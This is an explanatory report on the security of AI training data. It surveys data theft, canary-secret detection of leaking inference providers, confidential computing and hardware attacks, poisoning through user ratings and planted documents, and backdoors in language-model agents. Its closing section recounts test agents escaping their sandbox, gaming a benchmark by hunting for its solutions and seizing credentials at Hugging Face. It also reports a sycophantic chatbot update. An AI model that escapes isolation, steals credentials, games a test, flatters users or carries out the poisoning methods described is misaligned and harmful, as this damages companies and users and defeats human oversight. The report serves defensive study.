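A company can't prevent theft by blocking all access to its data, because training requires access. A large training run can use thousands of machines, which read different parts of the data at the same time. Before the run, programs remove duplicates, strip out names, discard spam and convert the text into numbers. Each typically reads one copy of the data and writes another. Engineers take samples to test their changes, and contractors receive batches to label.

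By the time training starts, the customer's message about rice could be in the raw log, the cleaned log, a reviewer's batch, a test sample and the finished training set. If the company backs up each of these once, it has ten copies. A thief needs only the least protected one, which in Together's case was a test sample.

Companies also lose track of copies of their data. In the survey that Lichtenberg describes, only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was. The others can't be sure that their access rules cover everything.

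### Ways to limit the loss

Credentials that expire quickly, for example after an hour, are much less useful to a thief who finds them late. Some of the keys from the LiteLLM attack still worked nearly five months afterwards, when one-hour keys would have expired. Short-lived credentials help less against a thief who is ready to use them. A million chats of 10 kilobytes each come to 10 gigabytes, which takes ten seconds to copy at a gigabyte per second. An intruder who controls a training machine can also request a new credential whenever the old one expires, just as the training program does. Short-lived credentials require a system that issues them around the clock, and if it fails, a training run that lasts for weeks may stop.

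Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with each credential. A contractor's credential might open a single batch of chats. An engineer's might read a bucket but not create new users, which matters because thieves often use one credential to obtain another that lasts longer. However, engineers have to wait for permission when they start a new task, and somebody has to update the rules. Narrow permissions also do little to limit what the training program can read, because it needs the whole training set.

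The company can also encrypt parts of the data with separate keys, for example one for each month. A thief with access to only the March key can't read April's chats. Separate keys also make deletion easier, because destroying a key makes every file encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten backups. But accidentally losing a key makes those files unreadable too. And a training run on a full year of chats still needs all twelve keys.

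Deleting old data leaves less to steal. If a company collects chats at a steady rate and keeps them for three months instead of three years, a thief who copies the bucket gets about a twelfth as much. But the company can't use the deleted chats to train its next model, or check them if it suspects a year later that somebody poisoned the data. It can also delete only the copies it controls, as Notion found with its data at Fireworks.

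Nobody can steal data that a company never collected, so collecting less is the most reliable of these measures. It may also weaken the model the most, because rare questions and unusual mistakes are often what a model most needs to learn from. Companies can instead remove only the most dangerous details, but they will miss some, as Cursor did with the credentials in its coding traces.

### Two million planted secrets

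The security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts, each planted with its own secrets, to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the experiment uncovered breaches at three providers, other forms of prompt theft, and companies that ignored customers' privacy settings.

The planted secrets, which security engineers call canaries, included passwords, web links, references to private code repositories and keys for Amazon's cloud. The Amazon keys were real but opened only empty accounts, where Dragos could record every attempt to use them.

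Dragos put each secret into one prompt and sent it once to one provider, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). This allowed Dragos to identify leaks. If Dragos had sent the same key to three providers and somebody had used it, any of the three could have leaked it. Because each prompt had its own key, Dragos could look up a key and find the prompt, the model, the privacy setting and the route. A thief could hardly have guessed a key, since the secret part of an Amazon key has 40 random characters.

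A single stolen key still doesn't show which computer leaked it, because a prompt may pass through several companies. Many customers use a router, which forwards each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models. So Dragos tried to map the routes. It put the address of an image in its requests, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. It also sent slightly broken requests. Each router adds its own message to the error it receives from the next system, so the final error shows the chain of systems that handled the request. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* says that Dragos traced about two thousand routes, and that several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

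#### The three breaches

The earliest theft happened in mid-July. The largest involved about two hundred Amazon keys that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request that Dragos sent in those periods. None of the three providers noticed a breach until Dragos told them.

Thieves tested some of the keys within hours. They listed buckets, searched for more credentials and tried to create their own users, which would have let them keep access after the company cancelled the stolen key. Faisal mentions a key that Dragos planted on 21 October, which somebody first used the next day and was still using three weeks later. The thief seems to have been the same at two of the providers, because someone used secrets from both together, almost immediately, from one rented server.

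The accounts were empty, so these thieves gained nothing from the keys. But the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). That seems right for the late October periods, because an attacker who took every one of Dragos's requests was probably taking everyone else's, unless Dragos's stood out somehow.

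Some of the stolen prompts carried a request for zero data retention, under which the provider promises not to routinely store a prompt or its answer after processing it. This limits what a thief can later find in storage, but it doesn't help if the thief copies the prompt as it arrives. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos therefore thinks the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause, but if it is correct, no retention setting could have protected those prompts.

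#### Readers who didn't need to break in

Other people who read the data had ordinary access to it. In one online marketplace, people resell access to models, and requests go to whoever offers the lowest price. Some sellers turned on logging and read the prompts. One person on a home broadband line in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to Dragos's servers with them. Some customers may never have chosen such a seller, since Dragos found a router that was sending part of its traffic to the marketplace without disclosure. The router's operator later told Dragos that this had stopped.

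Systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection. An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used password, because security software often opens links automatically. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave this kind of explanation on 24 November. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said a monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, saved them in security logs and opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. MiniMax said it had disabled this where it had confirmed the problem, and had found no other disclosure to outsiders in the requests it checked.

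In one case the unnamed lab's behaviour went beyond automatic scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on six devices. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so somebody must have had a stored copy. KBY Technologies infers that the full prompt was stored, but a saved copy of the link would have been enough.

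#### OpenRouter's response and the limits of the study

On 22 November OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers from its service and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (one provider's entry point for one model). Some of these removals were precautions. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company notified all customers who might be affected, and that the tests showed no breach of its own systems. The company is now adapting Dragos's method for regular use, checking where providers forward requests, and asking for proof before it restores the label.

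OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, and neither company has said whether they are the three that attackers had breached. Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, but cites only a post on X.

The study is good evidence that strangers read prompts at several AI companies. It is much weaker evidence about stored training sets, because Dragos didn't test the buckets where companies keep them. A used key shows that someone read a prompt, but not whether they found the prompt in a training set or whether anyone trained a model on it. Unused keys are also hard to interpret, because a thief who wants training data has no reason to try every key in it.

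But the method can detect thefts from storage if the stored records happen to include a canary. The samples stolen from Together contained five fake credentials that security researchers had planted. A company could put canaries into its own training sets and treat any use of one as a sign of theft. This would take little effort, but it would detect only thieves who try the credentials, and only after they have the data.

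### Confidential computing

A company may want to train a model in the cloud without letting the cloud provider read the data. Confidential computing makes this possible with processors that isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including the software that the provider controls. The program can then work on unencrypted data that the provider can't see.

The difficulty is that the owner of the data has to send a decryption key to a machine in somebody else's building. Remote attestation addresses this: the processor produces a signed statement of which code it has loaded, and the owner checks the statement before releasing the key. Chen and colleagues built a training system called CITADEL++ on this principle, for organisations that want to train a model together without trusting each other. For a hospital, the process would work roughly like this:

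1. The hospital encrypts its patient records with its own key and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage. The storage service doesn't have the key.
2. The cloud provider starts the training program inside a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code in that machine and signs it with a secret key from inside the chip.
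4. A key service, which also runs on protected hardware and holds the hospital's key, checks that the signature came from a genuine chip. It also compares the fingerprint with that of the program the hospital agreed to.
5. If both are correct, the key service sends the hospital's key to the protected machine, which decrypts the records and trains on them.

If the provider had altered the program to copy the records somewhere else, the fingerprint would be different and the key service would not send the key. A thief with a stolen storage credential would also get only encrypted files, so the data is clearly better protected than in an ordinary bucket.

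The slowdown can be small. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots, in a sandbox that cut off the training code's access to the network and to shared storage. The sandbox added 3.6% overhead. Large AI companies are also interested in protected hardware. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such hardware for answering prompts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had published papers on the idea.

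Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. Chen and colleagues added their sandbox because a training program could be written to leak the records. They also note that attestation of protected virtual machines mostly covers the initial contents of memory. It can miss important parts of the operating system and later changes, so they added their own checks. Hiding the records from people also makes poisoned ones harder to notice.

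Code written in good faith can also contain mistakes. In November 2026 an attacker broke into NEAR AI, which sells confidential computing for AI, through a flaw in SGLang, the free software it used to run models. The flaw let the attacker run code on a server inside the protected environment. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests, including confidential ones, on that server on 8 November, though the company doesn't say that the attacker did so. The attestation would presumably have looked correct, since the server had started with the software customers expected.

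Phala, one of the providers that OpenRouter apparently removed, also runs models only on protected hardware. Miller notes that such providers are overrepresented among the three, since together they handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. With only three cases, this could easily be chance, but it does suggest that customers shouldn't treat the hardware as a substitute for ordinary security.

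#### Physical attacks on the hardware

The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, which sit on separate circuit boards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked the connection between the processor and the memory with an interposer, a small board that fits between them.

Battering RAM, published in autumn 2025 by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, used an interposer that cost about $50 and worked with DDR4, an older type of memory. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts, so it passes the processor's checks. Later it redirects some memory addresses to places the attacker controls. This let the researchers read protected data on Intel's SGX and defeat attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, so that a machine with a backdoor could pass for a clean one.

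TEE.fail, an October 2025 attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked on DDR5, the newer type of memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It recorded the encrypted traffic without changing it. The processors encrypted the same value at the same address identically each time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. They extracted the keys that chips use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the owner of the data would then send the decryption key to the attacker.

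Another attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes how the attack uses a DDR5 interposer to return old encrypted data to the processor. The processor can accept this data as current because it was correctly encrypted when the processor wrote it.

All of these attacks require someone to open the server, fit the interposer and control the server's software. A remote criminal with a stolen password can't do this alone. Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable for customers who mainly fear remote hackers, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the machine's operator, whose staff can open it. These customers still depend on the data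 centre's guards, cameras and hiring practices. A large cloud provider can probably offer better ones than a small company with rented racks.

### Leaving the data on customers' devices

A company can also train a model without collecting the records, which leaves no central store of them for a thief to copy. In federated learning, the company sends the current model to customers' phones, or to the computers of hospitals or banks. Each device trains the model a little on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights. The company's server averages the changes, updates the model and sends it out again.

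The changes can still reveal the records behind them. Consider a very small model that predicts something from a person's age:

prediction = w × age + b

Here w and b are the weights. If the device trains on one person by the usual method, the change to b is proportional to the prediction error, and the change to w is proportional to the error multiplied by the person's age. Suppose the server receives a change of 0.02 for b and 0.68 for w. It can divide 0.68 by 0.02 to get the person's age, 34.

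Real models have many more weights, and a device usually combines many records into one update, so simple division no longer works. But Chen and colleagues cite attacks in which a malicious server reconstructs training data from the updates, or works out whether a particular person's record was used. Someone who breaks into an honest company's server could try the same attacks.

The standard way for companies to hide any one person's contribution is to limit how much each record can affect a model update and then add random noise. More noise improves privacy but usually makes the model less accurate. CITADEL++ combines this kind of noise with protected hardware, so it depends on that hardware.

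Federated learning moves some of the risk to the devices. The records stay on thousands or millions of phones and computers. Some of these devices are badly protected, but a thief who breaks into one gets only that customer's data. Each device also needs a copy of the model, which the company may have wanted to keep secret. The company can no longer read the records it trains on, and a customer who controls the device can change them before training, or skip the training and send an invented update.

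## What can a malicious customer change through the data a company collects?

A malicious customer has far less control over a training set than someone who can write to the storage bucket. The customer can type messages, upload files and rate answers, but the company decides what to train on, and the model writes the replies in each chat. People have misused even this limited access, and researchers have recently measured how much it can change, which depends heavily on the goal. A few hundred records may be enough to make a model favour something it can already do, while teaching it a new falsehood seems to take many more.

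### Misuse of real products

Gmail's spam filter learns from users who mark messages as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to get more spam through. They were trying to shift the boundary the filter had learned between good and bad mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, does not report whether any succeeded.

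Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute to training. This makes an attack more expensive, but it also gives attackers a reason to get more accounts. Bursztein mentions busy black markets that sell accounts and internet addresses for getting around such limits.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the best-known case of users corrupting an AI system, but it's unclear how much they changed it. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016, and in less than a day it was praising Hitler and saying that feminists should die. Microsoft called the episode a "coordinated attack". Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it, but CNN (2016) reported that it would also repeat anything that followed the words "repeat after me". A program can repeat text without learning from it, so some of Tay's worst posts don't show that its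 users had changed it. Other users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements, and it's hard to tell how much of that was learned.

The best evidence that ratings can change a large commercial chatbot comes from a case without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

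Preference training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and OpenAI's score combines several signals, roughly like this:

score = a × (main signal) + b × (users' ratings) + other signals

A flattering answer gains nothing from being popular if b is zero, but if b is large enough, a popular answer can beat one that the main signal prefers. OpenAI believes that the update weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes, including the use of ratings, may have contributed.

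OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

These ratings came from ordinary users, most of whom presumably rated sincerely. The case is therefore good evidence that ratings can change a model's behaviour, but weak evidence that a small group could do so on purpose. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, suggests that such a group might prompt the model to give biased or ideological answers, then give those answers a thumbs up.

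### How a customer can reinforce an answer without writing it

Suppose a malicious customer wants a chatbot to tell everyone that cooked rice keeps for three weeks. Typing this claim into the chat may not help, because preference training works on the chatbot's answers, not the customer's messages. The customer can upvote the claim only if the chatbot makes it first.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a simple way around this. The attacker gives the chatbot a true answer and a false one and asks it to choose between them at random. The attacker then clicks thumbs up if the chatbot picks the false answer and thumbs down if it picks the true one.

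The training program then receives a prompt, an answer and a rating. It makes the upvoted answer more likely after that prompt, and some of this change carries over to similar prompts. To strengthen the effect, Hillel and colleagues also tried adding the target question to the request. In the rice example, the attacker would add "How long does cooked rice keep?" so that training might link the false answer to the question other customers will ask.

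Most of their experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. For each answer it calculates how far the model has moved:

r = log (probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer before training)

KTO increases r for answers with a thumbs up and decreases it for answers with a thumbs down, while limiting how far the model moves from where it started.

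The random choice is important because an upvote teaches the most when the model is undecided. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gives the false one with probability p. The attacker gets to upvote it in a share p of the attempts. Each upvote then changes the model's underlying score for that answer by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already nearly certain can't become much more likely. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to:

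p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is one half, but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. So an attacker who gets the model to choose at random can have about 25 times as much effect per attempt as one who waits for a rare mistake.

Models follow such requests, though not with perfect randomness. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. Two smaller models that anyone can download, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it 47% and 68% of the time. Hillel and colleagues trained only the two smaller models, so the GPT-5 result shows that the first step works on a stronger model, but not whether the training would.

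### What the ratings changed

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, which has 7 billion weights. Hillel and colleagues usually trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them (10%) poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They had three goals: to make the model describe invented animals such as the "wag" as real, repeat false financial news, and write code that skips a security check when it connects to a website.

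The researchers first measured what preference training could do if the attacker could write false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the false claim about the animals in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. So preference training can change what a model presents as fact as well as its tone, and a general test may not detect the change.

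With only prompts and ratings, the attacker did much worse on open questions:

| Goal | Poisoned examples | False or insecure choice, multiple choice | False or insecure answer, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 65%, up from 5% (51% without the target question) | No effect |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 80.7%, up from 34% | No effect |
| False financial news | 100 added to 10,000 clean ones (about 1%) | 73% | Not reported |
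| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals and false news | 10%, 30% or 40% of sets of 1,000 to 5,000 | Not reported | No effect |
| Preliminary test with more poison | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | Not reported | 16% |

The multiple-choice questions had two answers, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The 51% for the animals may mean the attack made the model unsure rather than convinced. The results of 65% and 80.7% are harder to explain as guessing. But the open questions are closer to ordinary use, because a customer who asks a chatbot about an animal doesn't usually supply two answers to choose from. On those questions, even 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had no effect on claims about animals or news.

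Insecure code was the exception, and after training on 200 poisoned examples, the model produced the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to replace its existing knowledge. That fits what happened at OpenAI, since a chatbot that can be polite can already produce flattery. It also means that an attacker may have more success encouraging bad behaviour the model has already learned than teaching it false facts.

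The method of training matters too. With DPO, a common alternative to KTO that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the attack had an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls this comparable to the KTO results, but on multiple choice it is clearly weaker. (Its wording doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase.)

These experiments differ greatly from an attack on a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues built the logs themselves instead of collecting them through a product. They trained small models, and each run took less than an hour on one AI chip. They did not filter the ratings, though two hundred requests for a random choice between two supplied sentences would look odd to anyone who read them. A large company would also combine ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI did, and might train on far more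 ratings. The most diluted test had one poisoned example for every hundred clean ones, and a malicious customer's ratings would probably make up a much smaller share of a popular chatbot's data.

How much comfort a company can take from that last point depends on whether dilution works.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data used to assume that an attacker has to control a certain share of it, typically 0.1%. If that is right, larger training sets offer protection, because the attacker has to write more to reach the same share. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set offers no protection and may contain more places to hide them.

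Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The standard training set for each size had about 20 tokens (word fragments, not credentials) per weight, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places.

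Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested.

The table compares this result with the old assumption. The last column follows from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

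| Model size | Training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

In the experiment, attacking the larger model took 250 documents, the same number as for the smaller model. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, the larger model would have required more than 20 times as many.

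One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the dilution. Another is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the lesson that gibberish follows it. The rice example is different, because ordinary text probably contains a lot of correct advice on storing rice that contradicts the false claim.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where companies are more likely to use customer data. They trained an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They got similar results when they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service. Hillel and colleagues' results with false news also suggest this pattern, since 100 poisoned ratings still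 worked among 10,000 clean ones.

#### The number depends on the behaviour

The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour, writing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that this figure doesn't prove 250 documents could teach one of today's leading models to steal data, a more complicated task. The largest model in the experiment was also much smaller than the leading ones.

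*SilentCall* (2026) shows how much the number of poisoned examples needed can vary. The study tried to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can operate other software, to secretly use one of its tools when a trigger appeared. The backdoor counted as installed if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, this never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it became common at about 1,000. The poisoned share of the training set again made little difference, since runs with too few poisoned examples failed even when these were nearly half the set.

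The number of poisoned records needed seems to depend on the behaviour and not to grow much with the amount of clean data. This still favours the attacker as training sets grow, but a company can't treat 250 as a general threshold and assume that 200 records are safe.

Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to produce a backdoor. Mixing in clean examples with the same task and format made the backdoor reliable. The paper's explanation is that if every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model cannot learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. The clean examples show it what to do when the trigger is missing. In *SilentCall*, too, clean data kept the behaviour dependent on the trigger. An attacker who supplied more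 poisoned examples than there were clean ones risked making the behaviour appear without the trigger, where anyone might notice it.

#### Documents and chats are different

Souly and colleagues gave their attacker control over every word of each poisoned document. A customer has less control over a chat. If a company trains on uploaded files or on whole conversations as plain text, the customer can put both the trigger and the behaviour in a file or a long message. But companies often train a chatbot only to predict its own side of the conversation. The customer's messages then serve as context, so a malicious customer has to get the chatbot to say the harmful part, as in the ratings attack.

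Nobody has shown that 250 ordinary chats can have the same effect as 250 documents did, though a determined customer could write that many messages in a few days.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

The training that follows pretraining could remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors survive all the stages that turn a pretrained model into a product.

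In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned up to 0.1% of it. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They did this in three more stages, all with clean data: fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks and received rewards for completing them.

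The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. Since the attacker can replace that program at any time, one backdoor could be used for many later attacks. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear without the attacker's help when that company's staff used the agent.

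They also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Some imitated a conversation in which an agent sees the trigger and runs the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example as part of a technical note. The prose worked far better. In the 4-billion-weight model, attacks using the file path succeeded 92.7% of the time with the prose, compared with 3.2% with the imitated conversations. This may be because later training gives the model new habits for conversations but doesn't correct what it has learned as a fact.

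The later stages hardly weakened this backdoor. With the prose documents, the success rates in the 4-billion-weight model were:

| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor also stayed hidden in ordinary use. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their general abilities were about the same as those of clean models. Tests of the finished model would have to determine whether a company could find such a backdoor in other ways.

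The success rates need some care, because Hu and colleagues ran each test request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. If the agent does so with probability q on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − q)³²

With this formula, a rate of 92.7% could correspond to a q of only about 8%, so such a rate doesn't mean that the agent obeyed nearly every time. The measure still makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, because a popular agent may meet the trigger thousands of times.

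To poison 0.1% of the training text, the attacker also had to supply about 500,000 documents, which is a very large amount for a customer. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with the rare string and only in single training runs. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. With 20 times as much poison, or 0.01% of the text, that figure fell to 0.8%, so the results at this level are mostly noise. Still, the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that some of the backdoor remained.

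Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This trend is worrying for companies with much larger models, though three sizes are not many to extrapolate from. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment can't show whether the number of documents an attacker needs stays fixed as the training set grows.

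Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, give some independent support for the basic threat. They reproduced earlier pretraining attacks in a 1.5-billion-weight model, and a trigger made the model reveal much more of the text in its prompt. They also poisoned about 0.1% of the data, so their result confirms that the attack works at that share but provides little evidence about smaller amounts.

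Backdoors planted during fine-tuning can also survive later training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), further fine-tuning on clean data removed roughly half of an agent backdoor's success, and reinforcement learning left most of the rest. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoning less than 1% of the fine-tuning data planted a backdoor so weak that it almost never showed. Ordinary reinforcement learning then strengthened it without any more poisoned data. A company that tests a model only before reinforcement learning may therefore miss a backdoor that becomes stronger later.

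### The case against alarm

Much of the research on poisoning has assumed very powerful attackers. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared these assumptions with a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. But 71.6% of the practitioners said third parties had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said it was public. For most of these companies, an attack that requires altering a fifth of the training data would be impractical.

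Grosse and colleagues don't dismiss the threat. They note that attackers can also alter data at its public source before a company collects it. Fewer than half of the practitioners whose training data was closed to third parties said that none of it came from public sources. About 48% of all participants said they fine-tuned other organisations' models, which could already contain a backdoor.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection about federated learning, in which customers' devices train the model and send back changes to its weights. Research papers had assumed that attackers could control up to 25% of the devices. Google's Gboard keyboard, which learns to predict the next word this way, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to reach that share.

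They therefore tested smaller attacks with plain averaging, the simplest way to combine the devices' changes. When 0.1% of the devices trained on false data, accuracy on three standard tasks fell by 0.1 to 2 percentage points. Attackers who manipulated the changes directly did more damage, reducing accuracy by about 4 to 10 points with only 0.01% of the devices. But even 0.01% of Gboard's installations would be 100,000 phones.

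Simple defences removed most of the remaining effect. The server can shrink any unusually large change before averaging it, so no single device has much influence. It can also limit how much data each device contributes, which works well against customers who falsify their data but run the company's software honestly. With such defences, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

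### How far the newer results answer it

The objection about shares is now much weaker. Souly and colleagues succeeded by poisoning 0.00016% of the training text, about 60,000 times less than the 10% at the lower end of the range that Grosse and colleagues criticised. The fine-tuning and ratings experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Limiting outsiders to a tiny part of the data therefore does not rule out every attack.

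The point about access still stands, because all of these experiments start with the poisoned records already in the training set. A company that trains only on measurements from its own machines has little reason to worry about its customers, but one that trains on customers' chats gives them access by design. The survey may not capture this, because it grouped clients with employees as people inside the company, while the 71.6% figure describes access by third parties. A respondent could truthfully report no third-party access even if the product saved thousands of customers' messages for training every day. The survey also dates from the spring and summer of 2023, before some consumer chatbots adopted their current training policies.

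The newer experiments don't contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues, who studied attempts to make a model worse at everything. Such an attacker has to outweigh the data from all the honest customers, which keeps training the model to give good answers. Honest data has much less effect on a backdoor, because it rarely contains the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors and other narrowly targeted attacks out of their main study, so a company can't use their results to dismiss those attacks. The results do suggest that a malicious customer is unlikely to ruin a widely used model as a whole.

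The advice to limit each customer's contribution also applies to chats and ratings. If a company used at most ten records from each account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply the 200 ratings that made a small model write insecure code, and 25 for the 250 documents that planted a gibberish-producing backdoor. The 2,500 documents that left a faint backdoor in an agent would take 250 accounts, and the 500,000 that left the strongest backdoor would take 50,000. People who already buy accounts to send spam could probably afford the first two or three of these attacks. The last would be expensive and hard to hide. The limit works only if the company can still tell which records came from the same account after de-identifying them.

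## How do theft and poisoning help each other?

Theft and poisoning can each make the other easier. A malicious customer can only do what the product allows, and a thief with a read-only key can't change anything. But a malicious file from a stranger can let an intruder into a company's systems, and a credential stolen there may let them change data as well as copy it. Poisoned records can make a model reveal other people's records, and stolen records can show a poisoner what the company's filters let through. There is good evidence that malicious files can let intruders in, that credentials leak and that models can reveal records, though most of it comes from one break-in, one survey and one set of experiments. There is much less evidence that stolen data helps poisoners.

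### A dataset as the way in

Hugging Face runs programs that open uploaded datasets and show visitors the first rows. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company through these programs. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that a malicious dataset had made one of its machines run the intruder's code, and that the intruder had then accessed internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whose agents they were.

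Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment and went looking for the solutions to a test called ExploitGym. They inferred that Hugging Face might host them. OpenAI's longer technical report gives the sequence:

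1. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they permitted writing, and shared them with other agents.
2. On 11 July an agent published a dataset that gave files on Hugging Face's own machine as the place where its rows were stored. The program opened those files and returned their contents, which included credentials.
3. An agent then put a command into the description of a dataset, and the program ran it.
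4. The agents collected more credentials from the machines they now controlled. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access in several groups of machines.
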